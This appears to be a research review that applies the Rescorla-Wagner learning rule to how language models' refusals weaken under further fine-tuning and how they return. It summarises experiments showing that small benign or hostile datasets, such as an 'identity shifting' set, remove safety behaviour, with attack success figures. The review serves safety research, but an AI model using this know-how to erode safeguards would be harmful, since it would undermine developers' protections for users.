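To test for renewal, Qiao paired a cue with an outcome alongside one context token, extinguished the association alongside a second, and then tested the cue with the first token again. Softmax attention showed renewal of 38.8% with one layer and 43.8% with two. Of 21 models with error-correcting updates, 18 showed no renewal.

Softmax attention can produce renewal because it keeps the original pairings in memory. Suppose each feature that a query shares with a stored key multiplies that key's weight by *e*, about 2.7. After eight trials with the outcome in one context and eight without it in another, a query in the extinction context shares both cue and context with the extinction tokens but only the cue with the original tokens, so the original tokens get 27% of the weight. Back in the first context, they get 73%, and the response returns without any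 new learning. DeltaNet, by contrast, has only the table, and extinction has already subtracted the association from it.

Qiao's measure excludes the kind of renewal that the rule does predict, as in the earlier example of the dog. In that kind, the response returns because the separate strengths of the cue and the context add up. Qiao subtracts these additive effects to isolate memory for the combination of cue and context.

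The absence of renewal in DeltaNet is also weaker evidence of erasure than it appears. Extinction was especially strong in the three error-correcting models that showed renewal. In many of the others, it reduced the response so little that not much could return.

The evidence on relearning is clearer, at least for the bare rule. After extinction, one new pairing in DeltaNet produced 1.06 times the response of a fresh cue. The extra 6% would be expected from the 3% of strength that remained after extinction, so there were no real savings. Spontaneous recovery did not appear either. A two-layer DeltaNet seemed to recover by 8%, but the rise fell below 0.3% once Qiao kept the test within the sequence length used in training and subtracted the response to a cue that was new to the model. Tests of refusals need a similar baseline, because fine-tuning can make a model decline more requests of every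 kind.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not let a cue's history affect learning about that cue, so Qiao gave DeltaNet a running record of how large each cue's past errors had been. With hand-set parameters, this layer learned 1.75 times as fast about a cue with changeable outcomes as about a cue with a constant one. In trained models, the record raised accuracy by only 0.0033 when outcomes were slightly noisy and not at all when they were noisier, because a large error can mean either that the outcome has changed or that it is noisy.

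Qiao limits the correspondence to associations formed within the prompt and excludes the slow training of the weights. Qiao did not test the predictions on large models that combine error-correcting layers with softmax attention, such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear. These results do not show whether a refusal stored in the weights will survive fine-tuning.

### Good and bad documents in one prompt

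Language models often answer questions with the help of retrieved documents, some of which may be false or offensive. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, adapt the Rescorla-Wagner rule to describe how much each type of document influences the answer. Their Vᵢ is the probability that the model bases its answer on documents of type *i*, and they start from:

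ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ (λ − Vᵢ − γ × the sum of the other V's)

When γ is 1, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The derivation then assumes that the probabilities add up to 1 and sets λ to 1, which turns the bracket into (1 − γ)(1 − Vᵢ). At γ = 1 the bracket is zero because the combined prediction already equals the outcome, so the actual Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that nothing will ever change.

The adaptation works only if γ is below 1, which weakens the summed error. With γ at 0, it becomes the older Bush-Mosteller model. (The published formula divides by 1 − γ where the algebra multiplies. This should not affect the predicted curves, since Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficients from data.)

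This leaves a rule of diminishing returns, in which each extra document of one type closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. The first bad document should therefore do the most harm, as it did in the small model Qwen2. With twenty good documents, Qwen2 scored 74.1 out of 100 for response quality. Replacing one with an inappropriate document cut the score to 61.9, and replacing nineteen cut it to 47.8, so the first caused nearly half of the total drop. The decline was uneven, with a score of 54.6 for three bad documents and 59.3 for five.

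Wang and colleagues' equation resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule only loosely, and only in form. They fitted it to points sampled from the networks' own behaviour curves, and many other equations would also produce a steep drop followed by a gentle one. The network also receives all the documents at once, with no sequence of trials and no outcome to compare with a prediction. Wang and colleagues describe this side of the analogy as "static, one-shot inference".

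The proposed remedy, RW-Steering, is ordinary fine-tuning and does not use the equation. In the training examples, the model first judges each document and then answers, and extra examples contain only a few bad documents. RW-Steering raised the best model's average response quality by 39.8%. Qwen2's average rose from about 56 to 76, and its score stayed between 74 and 78 whatever the share of bad documents. GPT-4o scored the responses, and its scores broadly agreed with human ratings of 100 samples.

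In a comparison method more relevant to how long training lasts, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models to give good answers when two of every five documents were bad. They did well at that ratio but much worse at others, sometimes worse than models with no fine-tuning. Training on many different ratios reduced the problem. The trained behaviour had come to depend on the ratio, an incidental feature of the training examples, much as a refusal might come to depend on the chat format.

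### Conditioning by changing the weights

Leem, Keil and colleagues (2026), in *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran a Pavlovian experiment that changed the weights of an image network. They first trained the network to rate how pleasant pictures were from 1 to 9. They then had it rate emotional pictures shown beside striped patterns, with 45-degree stripes always next to unpleasant pictures and 135-degree stripes next to pleasant ones. Afterwards, the stripes alone shifted its ratings, and the effect generalised to other stimuli.

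Blocking should have made this difficult, because the network could already rate pictures without the stripes. But the 44 pictures were the most extreme in the collection, and Leem and colleagues had kept them out of the earlier training, so the network probably still misjudged them. That would have left an error that learning about the stripes could reduce. The experiment as described has no extinction phase, so it shows how a network acquires an association through weight updates but not how it loses one.

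Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021) studied extinction in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*. Their agent was a simulated robot that used a camera to navigate a T-shaped maze. A deep network estimated the value of each possible move, and training adjusted the weights to reduce a prediction error about reward. For the first 300 trials, under red light, the right arm of the maze gave a small reward and the left arm a much larger one. For the next 300, under white light, both arms gave only the small reward. The red light then returned for a final 300 trials, but the rewards stayed small.

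The agent kept turning left for about 50 trials after the extra reward stopped, then gradually lost the preference. When the red light came back, the agent turned left 59% more often than at the end of extinction. This renewal was weaker under lights of an intermediate colour, and weaker still when the colour was less like the original red.

Renewal depended on what the agent trained on during extinction. It stored its last 5,000 experiences and trained on random samples of them, so it was still training on rewarded left turns under red light while it learned that left turns under white light earned nothing extra. To fit both, the network had to separate the two contexts. Walther and colleagues found that its upper layers treated red and white scenes alike after the first phase but distinguished them clearly after extinction. When they cut the memory to 150 experiences, the agent lost the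 preference faster and showed no renewal, because the new training had overwritten the old.

A network undergoing ordinary fine-tuning is more like the agent with 150 experiences, since the customer's data usually contains none of the original safety examples. This evidence suggests that a network that stops refusing after such fine-tuning would not start again when the chat format changes back. Mixing old safety examples into hostile data might instead teach the model to refuse in the format of the old examples and comply in the format of the new ones, so a safety test in the old format would miss the damage.

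Renewal also depended on exploration. In a second maze, agents learned to walk around an area that gave shocks, and Walther and colleagues then switched the shocks off. Agents that rarely tried random moves kept to their old path and showed almost no renewal, since they had never extinguished the avoidance. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for hostile reinforcement learning.

*A Biologically Plausible Architecture of the Striatum to Solve Context-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar recovery in another simulated agent. The agent abandoned its first policy when the context changed, but regained it almost immediately when the original context reappeared.

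### Relearning part of a set restores the rest

*What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) lists animals' fast relearning after extinction among abilities that are hard to reconcile with how artificial networks train and behave. But a form of this faster relearning, known as savings, appeared in a small network almost forty years ago.

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network with one hidden layer on 100 random pairs of input and output patterns until it reproduced them perfectly. They then trained it on five new pairs, which damaged its performance on the original 100, and retrained it on only some of the originals. Early in retraining, performance on the pairs they left out improved almost as much as performance on the pairs they included, even when they included only ten. The pairs were random,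 so no pair contained information about another.

The explanation is that the damage to different pairs has a common cause. If the new training has raised a weight that two old pairs both use, both outputs tend to be too high, and correcting one also lowers the other. Hinton and Plaut worked out the size of the effect for a network with no hidden layer, random noise in the weights, and inputs that are randomly 0 or 1. At the start of retraining, correcting one pair improves another by an average of 0.25 times as much as correcting that other pair directly. If *m* pairs are retrained together, the ratio of improvement in an omitted pair to that in a retrained one is:

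0.25*m* / (1 + 0.25(*m* − 1))

This gives 0.94 for fifty retrained pairs and 0.77 for ten. The benefit shrinks as retraining continues. It also depends on overlap between the inputs, so two pairs whose inputs share nothing do not help each other.

Each connection in the network had a slow weight and a fast one that decayed towards zero, so the old memories could return temporarily without erasing the new ones. The same analysis applies to a network with ordinary weights. A one-layer network trained on squared error follows the delta rule, so these savings are a consequence of the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The rule predicts slow relearning for a single association that has fallen to zero, but when many associations share weights and later training has only disturbed them, retraining a few can restore the others.

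If refusals behave this way, a developer could restore many of the refusals lost in benign fine-tuning by training the model on a small set of refusal examples, including refusals on topics the set does not cover. The same effect would work against machine unlearning, because retraining a model on a few of the removed facts could bring back others.

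## Experiments on refusals under further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples removes refusals quickly, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule's account of extinction predicts. Fine-tuning on harmless data is a harder test of the rule, which predicts that such data weakens refusals only through features that benign and harmful requests share, that the loss has a limit, and that only retraining can restore the lost refusals. Many experiments bear on these predictions, though none was designed to test the rule.

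### One hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested each model as released and after extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. The larger set paired highly harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o. After training on either set, the models answered none of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a standard test set.

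Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned every version on Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers. With 100 examples, 20 examples per update and five passes through the data, each model's weights changed only 25 times. GPT-4o mini judged the replies to harmful requests. The table shows the percentage it found unsafe. (ASAM is a training method that avoids sensitive regions of the weights.)

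| Model and extra safety training | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 | ASAM, 100 | ASAM, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 63.3 | 68.5 |
| Llama, 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 | 77.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 | 42.1 | 49.4 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 32.7 | 60.3 |
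| Qwen, 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 | 18.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 24.5 | 34.2 |

When all the weights were trainable, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the rate at which models with extra safety training complied with harmful requests from 0% to between 59.6% and 85.7%. Dolly, another general instruction dataset, had a similar effect. Alpaca raised the rate from 0% to 67.0% in a Llama model that had learned its refusals through DPO.

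The damage stopped growing. In five of the six rows, the harmful-compliance rate was lower after 5,000 examples than after 100, and the DPO model's rate rose by less than one point. This is roughly what the rule predicts. In the insurance example, 100 distinct benign requests bring refusal to within 0.005 of its floor, so another 4,900 can barely lower it further. Cross-entropy loss should cause a slow further decline in refusal, but none appeared.

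A limit of this sort offers little reassurance because it applies to associative strength. If these models reached a floor, it was below the threshold for refusing most of the test requests.

For both models and both datasets, the versions with 256 extra safety examples answered more harmful requests than the released models did after the same benign fine-tuning, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Under the rule, extra refusal training can only add strength to the features that mark a request as harmful, so these versions should have been at least as safe. The versions with 10,000 examples were safer than the released models in three of the four comparisons. Some of this may be noise, since each figure averages only two runs.

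### Similar data and surprising data

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the damage a training step does to a refusal is the product of the learning rate, the prediction error, and the similarity between the training request and the refused request. Experiments on language models have varied all three, but seldom one at a time.

To vary similarity, Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted little with safety. They fine-tuned the Llama versions on these examples and compared the results with those from fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

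| Extra safety training | Random examples | Low conflict, method 1 | Low conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Low-conflict data did less damage in five of the six comparisons, and in one it cut the harmful-compliance rate from 83.0% to 54.2%. In the sixth, it raised the rate from 63.4% to 70.6%. Guo and colleagues write that the second method "exhibits the same overall trend" as the first, which overlooks this reversal. They also describe the damage from low-conflict and random data as comparable and conclude that gradient conflict is not the main cause. Their figures suggest that conflict accounts for up to a third of the damage and that avoiding it is far from enough to protect refusals.

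The remaining damage is consistent with the rule, which predicts no damage only when the fine-tuning examples share nothing with harmful requests. Even the least conflicting examples share a chat format with them. The methods also rank examples before fine-tuning starts, and in a deep network similarity can change as the weights change. A cleaner test would need benign examples with no similarity to harmful requests, which may not exist for a chat model.

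The evidence on prediction error is better. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights on the questions in Dolly and Alpaca. Some runs used the datasets' answers as targets and others used answers the model had written earlier, with the same questions and training procedure. Training on the model's own answers reduced safety far less. On Dolly's questions, the model trained on its own answers was slightly safer after one pass through the data than before training, and only slightly less safe by the end.

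The rule explains this simply, because when the model samples each token from its own probabilities, the pushes on the token scores (target minus predicted probability) average out to zero. The 14,624 training examples all used the same chat format as the harmful requests, but they produced hardly any error that the format could carry over to those requests. General damage from changing the weights would have weakened refusals in both sets of runs. Alternatively, a model's own answers probably keep the cautious style it learned in safety training, and practising that style might itself protect refusals.

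Prediction error might also explain why some benign datasets do so little harm. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three instruction datasets. The model answered 16.0% of harmful requests after training on Dolly and 18.5% after Alpaca, but none after 15,000 examples from Orca and 0.2% after 50,000. Orca was the most similar of the three to a set of safety examples, but its similarity score was just 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Kim and colleagues thought too low to fully explain the result. Orca contains detailed explanations by GPT-4, and perhaps these were closer to what a chat model would have written anyway. Measuring the model's initial loss on each dataset would be an easy way to check.

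### The size of the steps

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the loss of safety that researchers blame on benign data. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, and the number of batches whose gradients they combined before each weight update. Models learn more slowly with smaller learning rates and larger batches, so they gave those runs more passes through the data.

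The best settings cut harmful compliance from 16.0% to 4.6% with Dolly and from 18.5% to 8.1% with Alpaca. The models remained about as useful. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to general instructions out of 10, the Dolly model rose from 4.46 to 4.89 and the Alpaca model fell from 4.98 to 4.67. Tuning the settings also reduced harmful compliance in two other models trained on Dolly, from 63.5% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% in Phi-3.

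It helped less with disguised harmful requests. The tuned Llama model still answered 48.9% of those in the WildJailbreak collection, compared with 57.5% under ordinary settings. Kim and colleagues do not give the model's score before fine-tuning, so some of those failures may predate it. The tuned models were also less helpful with harmless requests from the same collection.

This objection applies to Guo and colleagues' experiments. They trained all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00005, and at that rate Kim and colleagues found that harmful compliance stayed high however many passes they made. Llama's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Customers would have little reason to deploy that model, so its 71.2% harmful-compliance rate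 is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

Qwen's results are harder to dismiss because its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, while its harmful-compliance rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Harsh training settings probably explain a good part of the loss of refusals, but refusals were still much more fragile than general knowledge.

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the learning rate should matter less than this. As long as training doesn't diverge, the learning rate changes how quickly refusal reaches its floor, but not the floor itself. Kim and colleagues' models learned the new data, so training presumably didn't diverge for most of them, yet the training settings affected how much refusal was left.

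Overshooting could reconcile these findings. The weight on the shared chat format would probably overshoot first, because that format is what the inputs have most in common. In the insurance example with 100 benign requests, suppose each update uses the gradient averaged over all of them. At a learning rate of 1.5, refusal drops from 1 to 0.25 after the first update, far below its floor. It then rises to 0.64, falls to 0.44 and eventually settles at about 0.505. Someone who stopped training after one update would therefore find a much less safe model than someone who continued.

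In some experiments, safety falls and then recovers. At a learning rate of 0.00002, Kim and colleagues found that harmful compliance fell from 15.6% to 8.6% with more passes. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on five benign datasets. Safety generally worsened in the first two passes and improved by the fifth. For both models with eight billion weights, the final rate of harmful replies was close to the original. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the cause of the recovery is not yet clear. Overshooting might explain it, but nobody has measured whether the steps were large enough to overshoot. In Fraser and colleagues' runs, harmful compliance either kept rising or stayed at its new, higher level.

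Kim and colleagues also found that models whose weights had moved further tended to be less safe. LoRA keeps the movement small, and in Guo and colleagues' experiments it protected refusals well at first. After 100 examples, the Qwen versions answered at most 4.5% of harmful requests, though the Llama version with 256 safety examples answered 24.5%. After 5,000 examples, every version answered more of them, between 9.1% and 58.8%. The models lost little general knowledge, so harsh training is a less convincing explanation here. A company that used LoRA on a few thousand insurance summaries would have good reason to worry.

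ASAM, or adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, was less effective. At each step it calculates the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training towards regions where small changes in the weights affect the loss less. After 100 examples it had helped Qwen considerably and Llama only modestly, but by 5,000 much of the benefit for Qwen had gone. Both methods might only delay the approach to the same floor. Testing this would require training until the rates level off.

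### What remains after the refusals stop

If fine-tuning erased refusals, a harmful request should no longer trigger any sign of refusal inside the network. Guo and colleagues looked for such signs in the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples. They converted the network's internal state after each layer into scores for possible next words, as if that layer were the last. They compared the highest score among words that begin refusals with the highest among words that begin compliant answers.

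Before benign fine-tuning, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. The model still had a tendency to refuse, but its tendency to answer was stronger. The rule predicts this result when benign training removes only the part of a refusal that depends on shared features.

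Another experiment ran the same harmful requests through the safe model from before fine-tuning and copied its internal state into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, at the point where the reply begins. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the original gap between the refusal and compliance scores. Copying in the other direction made the safe model favour compliance.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the behaviour changed in the final layer. The 96.9% is weak evidence for this, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the scores for the next word, so copying it would restore most of the gap wherever in the network the damage had occurred. Copying the states of earlier layers restored less, which is more informative and suggests that the late layers contribute to the damage. But each copy replaced the state at only one position, so the fine-tuned model's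 processing of the rest of the prompt could still affect the later layers.

Guo and colleagues' explanation of why refusals are fragile has a similar difficulty. They measured how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to changes in different parts of the weights. As in Springer and colleagues' work, a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, sensitivity in one of the last layer's weight matrices had grown 11.2 times for refusals, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. They think this makes the route from recognising harm to refusing easier to disrupt.

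However, their measure uses gradients towards a refusal, and those gradients contain the prediction error. A model that is almost certain to refuse has a tiny error and therefore tiny gradients, and both grow once it stops refusing. The loss of refusals may explain part of the increase in sensitivity, but it would not explain why the middle layers became less sensitive.

Retraining restored the refusals very quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, 10 safety examples returned harmful compliance to 0%. After 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Ten examples can't cover a broad safety test, so the model must have recovered refusals it did not practise. When Hinton and Plaut retrained a small network on part of what it had learned, it also recovered material that was not in the retraining set.

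The rule can account for this fast recovery, since refusals can stop while much of their strength remains just below the threshold. To show that relearning is faster than first learning, Guo and colleagues would also have needed to train a comparable model with no history of refusing and count the examples it needed to learn to refuse. It would also help to know whether the retrained models began to refuse harmless requests, which the general tests might not reveal because they used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

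Refusals also came back without any retraining when Guo and colleagues made the fine-tuned Llama models begin every reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Harmful compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. Almost any language model that has started to apologise will tend to carry on, so the fall alone doesn't prove much. But the difference between the two versions suggests that the larger safety set left behind a good deal of refusal that the ordinary test missed.

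*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports compatible evidence from a different method. Fine-tuned models kept much the same pattern of loss on harmful content, which suggests that safety behaviours had shifted to less influential parts of the weights rather than disappeared.

The idea that fine-tuning covers up earlier learning is older than these experiments. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied it in networks small enough for their internal workings to be examined. They trained a network on several tasks, including counting how often certain letters appear in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

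After fine-tuning, the network seemed to lose its ability to count a's. But when the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored it. Jain and colleagues call the small change made by fine-tuning a "wrapper" around an ability the network still has. They warn that fine-tuning on an apparently unrelated task could accidentally remove a safety wrapper.

They also ran the kind of control that the refusal experiments lack. They trained models to write short stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned the models to leave the twists out. In one version, the fine-tuned model still put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen one in pretraining. After 30 updates of training to write twists, the first model's share was 56% and the control's was 31%. After 300 updates the shares were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 the control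 had caught up. The first model learned much faster even though both had started at the same share, so some effect of its earlier training must have remained after the fine-tuning.

In a chatbot, refusal is a wrapper around the underlying ability to answer harmful requests. This fits the pattern in animals, where the second thing learned about a cue depends more on context than the first. Guo and colleagues also found that the wrapper can remain after it stops affecting behaviour.

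### Safety first or last

Under the rule, later training has the advantage because it can change weights that earlier training relied on, whether or not the earlier training concerned safety. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of order by training Llama-2-7B on one safety task and one ability task, in both orders. The ability tasks were science and common-sense questions. The safety tasks mainly involved recognising toxic statements and avoiding social stereotypes in answers, so the results are indirect evidence about refusals.

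In all nine pairings of a safety task with an ability task, the model forgot more of the first task when it was the safety task. Accuracy on the first task fell by an average of 17.9 points if it was a safety task and 3.8 points if it was an ability task. The largest drop was 46.9 points, on a test of social bias after training on common-sense questions.

Part of this difference comes from how far scores could fall. The models reached at least 90% on every safety task, but only about 61% on one of the ability tasks, where guessing between yes and no would score about 50%. Format also mattered, as the free-text safety task lost at most 4.4 points, although all three ability tasks had short, fixed answers. This fits the rule's emphasis on shared features.

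Ung and colleagues offer another explanation. After training on two of the three safety tasks, small changes in the weights raised the loss steeply. Across all six tasks, this steepness accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, though six is a small sample. A higher learning rate on the second task also caused more forgetting, in line with Kim and colleagues' results. Retraining on 5% of the safety data (about 113 examples) nearly restored the original performance.

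After the model learned to recognise toxic statements and was then trained on an ability task, its accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims, whatever the ability task. In one case the fall was 10 points larger than the average. An overall score could therefore hide a much larger loss of protection for one group.

### Problems with counting refusals

The differences in these experiments are often smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the same Llama model answered from 73% to 82% of harmful requests after four passes through Dolly, depending on the seed. Even repeated tests of one finished model gave different scores, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random.

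By that standard, the drop from 83.0% to 54.2% that Guo and colleagues report with low-conflict data is probably real, but the reversal from 63.4% to 70.6% could be chance. Guo and colleagues also give two figures for Llama with 10,000 safety examples after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, 59.6% in one comparison and 63.4% in another.

Automatic judges can label useless replies as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions whose answers were single letters. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, marked many of these replies as unsafe, though a single letter gives no useful help with a harmful request. For the most accurate Qwen model with four billion weights, the apparent rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. The model might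 have looked much safer than before on a test that counted only useful answers to harmful requests.

A model can also be safe without refusing, by giving a harmless general answer to a dangerous question. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that refusal and safety often moved in opposite directions in the smallest Llama model when it was trained on Alpaca. Between the first and fifth passes, harmful replies became less common while compliance increased. The earlier table of cues and outcomes records a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0, so it doesn't distinguish harmless answers from harmful ones.

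The choice of test can reverse the result. After training on maths problems, a Llama model with eight billion weights gave fewer harmful replies than the original on one set of requests and more on another. In Guo and colleagues' results, Llama trained on 10,000 extra safety examples and 100 benign ones was nearly ten times as compliant as Meta's released model on HEx-PHI, but slightly safer on StrongReject, with 47.0% safe replies against 44.8%. The HEx-PHI result suggests that benign fine-tuning destroyed most of the model's original safety, while the StrongReject result suggests that it removed little more than the effect of the extra safety training.

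Comparisons within a study, with the same test, the same judge and several seeds, are therefore more reliable than any single score.

### Models in use

Many people use models that someone other than the developer has fine-tuned. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) examined popular examples from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. It covered two community versions of each of six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Together, the models in the study had more than 60,000 downloads in the previous month. The researchers gave each model 2,400 prompts and used an automatic classifier to count toxic replies. The count measures hateful language, and a model could become more toxic without refusing any less.

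The results were hard to guess from the models' descriptions. An "uncensored" version of Llama-2 gave toxic replies to 10.0% of prompts, up from 6.3% for the original. A version of Gemma-2 also meant to refuse less gave toxic replies to only 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for the original. On the most provocative prompts, a version of Llama-3.1 for Chinese speakers was more toxic than the original, while a version for German speakers was less toxic. None of the community models' pages on Hugging Face listed any safety tests.

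Hawkins and colleagues also fine-tuned the six original models themselves, using LoRA and one pass through the Dolly dataset. Toxicity rose in five of them, with the largest increase in Google's Gemma-2B, from 1.1% to 8.8%. The researchers suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training or may just have learned from the new data. Forgetting should return toxicity to its level before safety training, while learning from the new data should bring different models to similar rates.

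The figures from Hawkins and colleagues fit the second explanation better, though six models are too few to settle the matter. The models' toxicity rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before fine-tuning on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% afterwards. The final rates did not follow the rates before safety training, which were available for four of the models. Gemma-2B had the lowest rate before safety training and ended up the most toxic, while Llama-2 had the highest and ended up the least toxic. We would expect this from the delta rule, because the latest targets determine the response wherever they share features with the test.

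These experiments all involve training that someone chose to do. Using a chatbot does not normally change its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze the weights of frontier models before release, so telling a chatbot it did well does not change them. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database.

When a refusal fades during a long chat, only the text in the model's context has changed. Its weights are the same, so a new chat would start with the refusal intact. The fading is therefore not extinction by weight updates, and the relevant experiments are those on learning from a prompt, such as Qiao's, rather than those on fine-tuning.

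No major chatbot provider appears to have switched to continually updating its models' weights, but this could change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, it would no longer be the model that its developer tested. Researchers are working on such systems. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting lessons from a model's conversations with users and then training them into its weights. The paper describes training before release as the prevailing practice.

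If a model kept training on its conversations with users, ordinary use would become benign fine-tuning, and there would be no final version to test. The Rescorla-Wagner rule suggests that the danger would depend on what the model was trained to reproduce. Training on replies the model had already given would produce little error, as in Fraser and colleagues' experiment, and should do little damage. Users' corrections differ from what the model wrote, so training on them would produce larger errors and be more likely to weaken its refusals.

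## Experiments on the amount of training

People use "overlearning" for three different results that a company could get by training a model's refusals for ten times as long. The extra training might change nothing that a test could detect, because the model had already stopped improving. This is training past the plateau, the meaning used so far. The extra training might instead make refusals so strong that later training or instructions could hardly change them, which is entrenchment. Or it might make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is over-refusal.

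A developer can train a model for longer by repeating the same examples or by adding new ones. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, repetition has no further effect once the prediction error reaches zero, but new examples can still shift refusal onto different features. Many experiments change both the number of repetitions and the number of distinct examples at once.

### Safety training in different amounts

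Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the company's question in *LoX*. They used DPO to train Llama-2-7B on 22,500, 32,800, 45,000 or 65,600 safety examples, then fine-tuned each version on school maths problems. Before the maths training, every version answered at most 1 of 100 harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test could not have distinguished them. After it, they answered 53%, 32%, 36% and 15% of harmful requests, respectively.

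This counts against the squared-error rule, at least if 22,500 examples, seen three times each, had already brought the error close to zero. It fits cross-entropy training better, because cross-entropy loss shrinks without reaching zero, so extra training keeps adding strength. The same is true of DPO's loss. In the earlier logit calculation, though, tripling the original training helps only modestly. When hostile examples have reduced the shorter-trained model's refusal rate to 50%, the longer-trained model still refuses 66% of the time. The difference was larger in Perin and colleagues' experiment, where the model refused 85% of requests after the largest amount of training and 47% after the smallest.

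The variety of examples could account for the rest. Every version made three passes through its data, so the number of distinct examples nearly tripled as weight updates rose from about 530 to about 1,540. The new examples may have covered more kinds of harm or supplied more contrasts between harmful and harmless requests. Even under the squared-error rule, either change could protect refusals. Separating the two explanations would require holding the examples fixed, varying only the number of passes, and then fine-tuning every version in the same way.

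Perin and colleagues also compared the smallest and largest doses in two models and after other kinds of fine-tuning. The table shows the rates of harmful compliance. "Identity shifting" is a hostile set of ten examples that train the model to obey absolutely.

| Model and safety examples | After maths | After Alpaca | After identity shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 22,500 | 47% | 69% | 69.3% |
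| Llama-2, 65,600 | 11% | 32% | 84.3% |
| Mistral, 22,500 | 12% | 80% | 48.3% |
| Mistral, 65,600 | 22% | 69% | 36.6% |

The Llama maths figures differ by a few points from those in the four-dose comparison, which gives a rough idea of the noise. More safety data clearly helped Llama against benign fine-tuning, but the model given more did worse against the hostile set. Mistral, which made only one pass through its safety data, did worse after maths with the larger dose. With 100 test requests, the difference between 12% and 22% could be chance. The identity-shifting figures are averages of three runs, and they are weak evidence because the runs for Mistral's larger dose gave 68%, 0% and 42%.

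The amount of *later* training matters less than one might expect. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating the benign data, with three passes instead of one, seldom changed harmful compliance much in English. Guo and colleagues' models, with all the weights trainable, also levelled off as the number of distinct examples grew. Both results fit the floor predicted by the squared-error rule better than the slow further decline predicted by cross-entropy. In the multilingual study, when the tests were in the language of the fine-tuning data, extra passes sometimes lowered harmful compliance, possibly because the models were becoming less able to answer any request.

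### Drift back towards pretraining

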